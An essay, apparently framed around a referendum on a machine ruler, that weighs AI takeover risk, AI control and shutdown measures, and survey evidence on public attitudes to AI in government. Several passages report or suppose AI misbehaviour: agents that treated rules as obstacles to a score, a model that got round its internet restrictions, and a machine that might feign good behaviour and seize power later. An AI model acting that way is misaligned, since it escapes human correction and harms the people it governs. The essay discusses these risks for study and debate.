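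Humans can be patient too. Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte swore loyalty to the French republic when he became its president in 1848 and overthrew it three years later.

### From agents to rulers

The agents of 2026 were doing narrow hacking exercises, often with safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* describes its own conditions as deliberately permissive. The agents were pursuing a good score, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that they were trying to govern anybody. A machine that has managed budgets successfully for twenty years has little in common with them, so a voter who rejects it only because of what they did is judging it by an unrepresentative group.

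Still, what went wrong is relevant to government, because the agents treated rules as obstacles to getting a score. An artificial ruler trying to lower the poverty rate could do the same by changing how officials count the poor or by ignoring a court that had blocked one of its programmes. OpenAI could shut its agents down once it noticed what they were doing, but nobody could shut down the machine after a yes vote.

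### Whether a machine would be the safer holder of power

A voter who relies on averages also has to consider the average for humans with unchecked power, which is dreadful. Leopold II of Belgium personally owned the Congo, and probably millions of people died while his regime extracted its rubber. Mao's Great Leap Forward led to a famine that killed tens of millions. A voter who cites the hacking agents as evidence against the machine but would accept a human dictator is ignoring the much larger body of evidence.

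Davidson (2025) leans towards thinking that an AI that seized control of the world would be less bad than a human who did. His rough note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, was written for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He argues that evolution favoured people who were selfish whenever they could get away with it, whereas developers mostly reward AIs for seeming kind and honest, and can watch them much more closely. He also thinks an AI that took over would be less likely than a human to be sadistic or vengeful.

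However, the average AI and the average human wouldn't seize power, so Davidson compares the ones that would. People know less about what future AIs will value than about what humans value, so the worst AIs may be much further below the AI average than the worst humans are below the human average. As an invented example, suppose the values of each group were scored, with higher scores for better values, and the scores followed a bell curve. AIs average 7 with a standard deviation of 4, humans average 5 with a standard deviation of 2, and only those who score below 2 would seize power. The AIs that seized power would then average about 0.1 and the humans about 1.1, even though AIs as a whole score higher.

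Davidson thinks a takeover by an AI would be only moderate evidence that its aims were bad. An AI with decent aims might also seize power if its training had failed to make it cooperative and law-abiding.

Others weigh the same considerations differently. A commenter on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on the forum LessWrong recalled that several people there had already considered the question and thought a human takeover was probably better in expectation. Events have also strengthened a doubt that Davidson raised himself. He expected developers to train future AIs more and more on automated tasks, which reward determination more than kindness. Investigators called the model behind most of the July attack the "highly-persistent internal model".

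Unlike Davidson's AIs, the machine in the referendum asked for power and has so far accepted the answer. That is some evidence in its favour, but a machine prepared to seize power later if refused would also ask first.

### The case for handing over

In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that humans should eventually let AIs make most high-stakes decisions. He thinks AIs could be much more virtuous than people, because developers can aim at virtue and evolution didn't. They could also be far more intelligent, and quick enough to cope with very fast technological change. He wants them to keep questioning their own values, since nearly every past society has made terrible moral mistakes and ours is unlikely to be the exception. He rejects a human veto because he thinks it would help no more than letting an amateur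 veto the chess champion Magnus Carlsen's moves.

He sets strict conditions for handing most decisions to AIs. People should first have strong evidence that the AIs aren't scheming. The AIs should be very good at moral philosophy, have stable preferences that change only for good reasons, and be immensely more intelligent than humans. They should also have already done well in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. If the handover happens early, he thinks there should ideally be a legal process for humans to take power back. He concedes that current models don't meet these conditions. The machine in the referendum might meet most of them, but it asked for permanent control, so even someone who supports handing decisions to AIs could have voted no.

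It is hard to tell when an AI is good enough at moral philosophy. An amateur who can't follow Carlsen's chess moves can still see that he wins, but there is no comparable test for justice. Bentham's Bulldog suggests asking professional philosophers whether an AI is better than the best of them. In a follow-up, Forethought's *Can AI do philosophy?*, he gives "maybe 60%" odds that it is possible, at least in principle, to build an AI that gets important moral questions right. Either way, he expects AIs to get closer to the answers than humans do.

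Some of Forethought's readers thought Bentham's Bulldog had overlooked who controls the AIs. He thinks one way to hand over power is to give AIs political rights, since their numbers would then give them most of it. A reader objected that powerful owners would produce vast numbers of AIs to vote for the owners' interests. Bentham's Bulldog replied that AIs controlled by corporations wouldn't be virtuous, and the reader answered that a company could make them virtuous to secure the handover and rewrite them afterwards. He proposes in the essay that AIs from several companies be required to agree on any plan, which would make this harder, but a few companies could still succeed by conspiring.

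Another reader worried that a being with no body can't appreciate what is at stake in a moral decision, and said the same of people who have spent their lives in an "affluent bubble".

### Keeping the machine obedient

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers relying on AIs to deal with the dangers of powerful AI, while humans keep control of long-run decisions about values, such as how to govern the Earth. The voters who kept the machine as a drafter chose something similar. They don't need to be as sure of its values as they would if it ruled, because they can still correct its mistakes.

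This control sometimes works. In September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training got round the restrictions on its internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that it also built a system that can cut off its research models' output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. But somebody has to know when to give the order, and in July OpenAI didn't detect suspicious activity until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who asks how people can "retain power forever" over machines far more powerful than themselves.

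An obedient machine is also only as good as the people who give it orders. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, an online essay, argues that even one person in sole command of an obedient superintelligence would probably produce good results. It claims that rulers have done harm mainly through greed, fear and ignorance, and that someone with unlimited wealth, no rivals and an honest adviser would have no need to mistreat anyone and would gradually become a better person. The essay puts the chance of a truly horrible ruler at 1 to 10 per cent.

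Nobody has ever held power that secure, so there is no direct evidence that such security improves people. Even a small risk of a bad ruler may be too high, since few of us would board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing. The argument also applies at least as well to a machine, if the machine has no greed or fear to begin with. Anyone who accepts the argument for a human ruler but not for an artificial one needs a further reason, which would have to come from the machine's values.

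### Evidence that would change a voter's mind

Distrust is caution rather than prejudice if evidence could overcome it. This test is hard to apply when a voter suspects that a machine is only pretending to be safe. If it behaves badly, she concludes that it is dangerous, and if it behaves well, she concludes that it is waiting for a chance to do harm. Witch-hunters reasoned like this when they treated a denial as a sign of guilt. But a machine really might be waiting for such a chance, and good behaviour under supervision can be weak evidence of safety.

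She can avoid this problem by asking for evidence that a machine feigning good motives would find hard to produce. Good conduct is more convincing if the machine had a real chance to gain power and no reason to think anyone was watching. Methods for reading a model's internal workings would also help, if they had already detected bad motives that researchers had planted in other models.

Some of this work has begun. Under an agreement of November 2026, a team from Apollo Research will spend four months inside OpenAI. It will assess whether training encouraged models to subvert their developers' intentions, whether hard testing can bring out such behaviour, whether models have tried it during internal use, and whether their reasoning would reveal it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but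 not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Reassuring findings from several such teams, with fewer restrictions on what they could publish, ought to make a cautious voter less worried.

How much evidence a voter can reasonably demand depends on how much power the machine would get. If it had run a city's buses well for ten years, the council might sensibly let it run the schools for one year, because the council could end the arrangement. If nobody could take back the machine's control, the voter may fairly say that no record would be enough, provided she says the same about a human. She is prejudiced if she can't name any evidence that would persuade her to let a machine run the buses for a year, or if she names some, gets it, and then asks for something else.

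## What people object to when they are asked

Researchers have mostly asked people about machines that would help or replace government officials, not about machines that would rule. The answers still give some evidence of whether people object to machines or to power that nobody can check.

### Losing control

Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment with 1,198 people in Britain. Each person read about three tasks: processing taxes, approving welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing defendants on bail. For each task, they read one of five versions, chosen at random. In one, human officials did the work. In another, AI did the routine parts and brought advantages such as efficiency. The other three listed the same advantages, but each added a different warning: that the state would come to depend on AI and lose its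 own expertise, that people might be unable to challenge the AI's decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

People then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they felt that they and their country were losing control over government decisions.

| What people read | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Human officials do the work | 4.14 |
| AI does it, with benefits | about 4.50 |
| The same, but decisions are hard to challenge | 5.36 |
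| The same, but the state can't do without the AI | 5.43 |
| The same, but nobody can see how the AI decides | 5.43 |

Describing AI favourably raised people's sense of lost control by 0.36 points, even though it also raised their trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. The warning about dependence added another 0.93 points. So people minded being unable to go back more than twice as much as they minded the use of AI itself. Whichever warning people were given, about two-thirds wanted the state to use less AI.

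It's hard to say what accounts for the 0.36 points. Wuttke and colleagues suggest that people may find AI alien. But one of their two questions asked whether "anonymous forces" make the decisions that affect one's life, and a computer fits that description better than a tax inspector. Some people may also have assumed, without being told so, that arguing with a computer would be useless.

The experiment also didn't test a case where the state couldn't get rid of human administrators. For example, a private firm might take over the tax office with its own staff, until no civil servant knew how to do the work. If people felt just as powerless then, they would be objecting to the state's dependence, whether on people or machines. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of the 0.93 points is specific to machines, especially since almost any warning would make people more negative.

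Surveys also suggest that people doubt how governments will use AI more than they doubt the results. The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports a 2025 survey of member countries in which 43 per cent of people were confident that AI would give them better tailored services and 42 per cent that it would cut costs. Only 35 per cent expected fair treatment, and 34 per cent expected governments to be open about using AI. These answers partly reflect people's views of government, since those who trust theirs tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI.

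### Advising and deciding

People object more to AI that takes over from politicians than to AI that helps them. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) surveyed 990 people in Britain and 2,117 in Japan in November 2024. On a scale from 1 to 5, British support averaged 2.12 for AI that helps members of parliament make better decisions, and 1.40 for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians". Nearly four in five Britons gave the second idea the lowest possible score. The Japanese averages were 2.48 and 2.21.

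A general dislike of machines doesn't explain the British answers very well. On average, respondents leaned slightly towards agreeing that AI has many beneficial applications, so many of those who refused to let it decide must have thought so too. Graduates were more favourable than others to AI that helps politicians, but less favourable to AI that replaces them. People on the right were a little more willing to accept both. Psychologists usually find more ethnic prejudice on the right, so this is weak evidence that refusing to let AI decide isn't part of the same attitude.

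People who said AI scared them were also less supportive of both ideas in both countries. The question about replacing politicians didn't cover whether anyone could overrule the machine, so someone who gave the idea the lowest score may have been rejecting a machine, an unaccountable decision-maker, or both.

Two earlier studies that Pickering and colleagues describe come closer to people's reasons. König found in 2023 that people who favour liberal or participatory democracy are more sceptical of AI in political decisions, especially at higher levels of authority, while those who mainly want efficient results are more favourable. In an experiment published the same year, Horvath and colleagues asked Britons to judge AI services with different features. Support rose when a service was accurate and transparent. It also rose when people could appeal, which would not matter to someone who objected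 to AI only because it is artificial. Support fell when private companies were involved.

In 2020, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich randomly assigned 572 people to read that EU politicians made decisions alone, that AI made them alone, or that the two made them together. People thought politicians alone gave citizens the most say. But they rated the decision process and its results no worse when AI took part alongside the politicians, and they tended to regard AI as illegitimate only when it decided alone. The study measured legitimacy in Weber's sense, meaning what people accept. It can't separate the two objections, because the AI-only version left nobody in the process whom voters could punish.

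### Seats for algorithms

IE University, a private university in Spain, has produced the most quoted figures on the subject, and they seem to contradict each other. Its *One in four Europeans favor artificial intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* reports a 2019 survey in eight countries, in which a quarter of people preferred AI to politicians for making important decisions about running their country. Two years later, the university reported that 51 per cent of Europeans, though only 31 per cent of Britons, would give parliamentary seats to algorithms.

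The question's wording explains some of the enthusiasm. The headline of The Next Web's *Majority of Europeans would replace government with AI* overstates the survey, which asked 2,769 people whether to reduce the number of national parliamentarians and give those seats to an algorithm. People could support that because they think there are too many politicians, and an algorithm with a few seats could still be outvoted every time. Even so, 54 per cent of Germans and 56 per cent of the Dutch opposed it, according to Protothema's *Most Europeans want MPs to be replaced by algorithms, survey shows* (2021). The philosopher Ted Lechterman recalls in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that Chinese respondents were keener than Europeans, while Americans were warier.

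The university's latest survey asked about work instead of parliament. In *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90 per cent of respondents preferred an imperfect human boss to a flawless AI. The survey covered over 3,000 adults in ten countries (IE University, *Europe Tilts East*). This is better evidence of a preference for humans as such, because the question presented the AI as better. But respondents may have doubted that an AI could be flawless, or may have expected a boss that never made mistakes to be hard on people who did. A boss also differs from a ruler in that employees can resign.

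*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025) describes a 2023 online experiment in Belgium in which general information about ethical AI had little effect on people's trust in government AI projects or their support for them. Their existing views about privacy, government and AI predicted their answers better. Resistance to evidence would be a sign of prejudice, but this experiment doesn't clearly show it. A general assurance that AI is ethical is poor evidence about any particular system, so a careful person wouldn't change her mind much because of it.

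### Albania's artificial minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that a computer system called Diella would join his cabinet. Diella had begun that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. Rama put it in charge of public procurement and said this would make government contracts completely free of corruption.

A week later Diella addressed parliament from a video screen, as an animated woman in traditional dress, while opposition members banged on their desks. The government used the speech to answer the objection that a minister must be human, pointing out on Diella's behalf that the constitution doesn't mention chromosomes, flesh or blood. This is more or less the argument that substrate is irrelevant.

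The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional and a stunt. Many other critics asked who would control the system and who would answer for its mistakes. The president's decree had made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella. Reuters quoted one Albanian on Facebook who expected even Diella to be corrupted, and another who thought the stealing would continue and Diella would get the blame. That December, prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders.

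These critics were mostly objecting to Rama and to Albanian corruption, and could have said much the same about a human minister who did whatever Rama wanted. But politicians and people who comment on Facebook aren't a representative sample, and opposition parties attack most of what a government does. Diella also never ruled and was closer to an official who took orders from Rama, so its reception is weak evidence of how Albanians would regard a machine that ruled them.

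### Mistakes and moral decisions

The clearest evidence of bias against machines comes from experiments unrelated to government. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey published five studies in which people could earn money from accurate forecasts of outcomes such as how well applicants to a business school would do there. They chose between an algorithm's forecasts and a human's, often their own. People who had seen the algorithm at work were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm that made a mistake than in a person who made one.

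Dietvorst and his colleagues called this algorithm aversion. It fits the definition of a bias, because people treated similar errors differently and lost money by doing so. In politics, a machine might lose more support over one bad budget than a minister would over two.

In a later paper, from 2018, the same three researchers let some people adjust the algorithm's forecasts. In one experiment, roughly 70 per cent of those who could adjust the forecasts chose to use the algorithm, compared with fewer than half of those who couldn't. It made little difference whether they could move a forecast by ten percentile points or only two. So people care about control, but they may settle for very little of it. A government could take advantage of this by giving citizens a right of appeal that rarely changes a decision.

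People sometimes prefer algorithms, however. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, showed them all the same advice and let them guess again. People who thought the advice came from an algorithm moved 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, compared with 30 per cent for those who thought it came from other people. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own, and national security professionals gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary people did. People could ignore the advice, so these results don't conflict with a refusal to let a machine decide.

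Moral decisions seem to provoke more resistance. In 2018 Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published nine studies of decisions in driving, law, medicine and war. People disliked machines making these decisions even when the outcome was good, partly because they believed machines can't fully think or feel. Limiting the machine to advice, or describing it as more expert or more capable of feeling, may have reduced the dislike but did not reliably eliminate it.

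This objection is to what machines are, so better elections and courts wouldn't remove it. But it isn't obviously a prejudice, since it resembles Susienka's argument about judges who can't appreciate what prison means. It would be harder to defend someone who still objected to a particular machine after learning that it could feel.

### Speciesism and other prejudices

Some psychologists have tested whether speciesism is psychologically similar to racism and sexism. *The Psychology of Speciesism* describes a scale that Caviola and two colleagues developed to measure speciesism. People rate how much they agree, for example, that humans have the right to use animals however they want. Those who scored higher also tended to score higher on racism, sexism and homophobia, and lower on empathy and open-minded thinking.

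One explanation for why speciesism and ethnic prejudice go together is social dominance orientation, the belief that inequality is justified and that stronger groups should dominate weaker ones. In 2016, Kristof Dhont and his colleagues found in studies in Belgium, Britain and the United States that this belief explained more of the link than authoritarian attitudes did.

Caviola found that people chose to favour humans only in small part because they thought humans were more intelligent or suffered more. *Speciesism in AI* (Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) reports that most adults would save a human stranger before a chimpanzee even if the human were no more intelligent. Williams would have expected this, since he thought people treat "it's a human being" as a sufficient reason on its own.

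People who refuse machine rulers may not have the same attitudes. Speciesism towards animals is about how to treat creatures in our power, while the referendum was about whether to come under the power of something stronger. Someone who believes that the strong should dominate the weak might hate humans losing their place at the top, or might accept the machine because it's stronger. The correlation could therefore be positive or negative, and neither Wuttke and colleagues nor Pickering and colleagues report any measure of racism, sexism or speciesism that would show which.

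### The experiment that would separate the reasons

Researchers could run the substitution test as a survey experiment. They would randomly assign each person to read about one of four rulers: a human citizens can remove, a human they can never remove, a machine they can remove, or a machine they can never remove. All four would have the same record, such as halving poverty in twenty years, and each person would say whether they accepted the ruler. With about 400 people per version, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points in acceptance between two versions.

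Here are some invented results, showing what percentage might accept each ruler:

| What people object to | Removable human | Removable machine | Irremovable human | Irremovable machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the lack of checks | 70 | 70 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the machine | 70 | 40 | 70 | 40 |
| Both | 70 | 50 | 25 | 5 |

None of the studies described above included all four versions. Wuttke and colleagues came closest, but they included no human officials who couldn't be removed, asked about administrators, and described the machine's benefits without giving human officials the same record. Starke and Lünich compared politicians with AI but didn't vary whether people could remove either.

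People in the experiment may not believe what they read about the machine, so researchers would have to ask whether they thought it performed as well as a human ruler and whether they thought anyone could remove it. Someone who thinks it couldn't be removed isn't judging a removable machine. Averages can also hide opposite preferences. If half the public would accept only human rulers and the other half only machines, the two would get equal support even though everyone cared whether the ruler was human.

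Asking each person about all four rulers would reveal this, but people who see the options side by side may give consistent answers to look fair. Researchers could ask one group about a single ruler and another group about all four, and compare the results.

Even if people clearly preferred removable humans to removable machines, they could have several reasons. To help distinguish these, another version could make the ruler a human mind running on a computer, with a childhood and a family. People who accept this ruler but not the machine don't object to a ruler merely for running on a computer. They may be loyal to humanity, or they may just think they know what humans want. If evidence about the machine's motives changed their minds, their objection would have come from distrust of the machine.

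### Where an attitude comes from

If the experiment found that most people refuse machines because they are machines, and that those people are also more hostile to immigrants, we would know something about what causes the refusal but not whether it is justified. Some studies have found that people who worry most about infection also tend to be more hostile to foreigners, but that doesn't make it unreasonable to wash one's hands.

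Caviola says that his research is descriptive and that its moral implications are a separate question. He adds that if we think racism is wrong and know that speciesism is psychologically related to it, we might wonder whether speciesism is wrong too. That is a fair reason to re-examine one's views, but doing so has to include assessing the arguments for them. The argument that a ruler that cannot be removed dominates its subjects is no better or worse when a racist makes it.

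Facts about the origins of a preference can also support opposite conclusions. Jotautaitė and colleagues mention a test in which two boats are sinking, one carrying people and the other dogs or pigs, and only one can be saved. Adults favour the humans much more than children do. A critic of speciesism could say that society teaches children a prejudice, while Williams could say that children take time to learn what other human beings mean to us.

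The origins of a preference do matter when it is used as evidence. If a man would distrust machines no matter how they behaved, his distrust is no evidence that they are dangerous. So the size of the voters' majority doesn't show that the machine is a threat unless their distrust responds to how machines behave. Likewise, if people favored giving algorithms parliamentary seats in 2021 mainly because they despised politicians, their answers are weak evidence of how well an algorithm would govern.

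Whether someone is prejudiced, though, does depend on why they refuse the machine. Psychologists could in principle show that many of the 70 per cent refused it only because it disgusts them. The machine's supporters would then be right to call those voters prejudiced, but they would still have to answer the other voters' objections.
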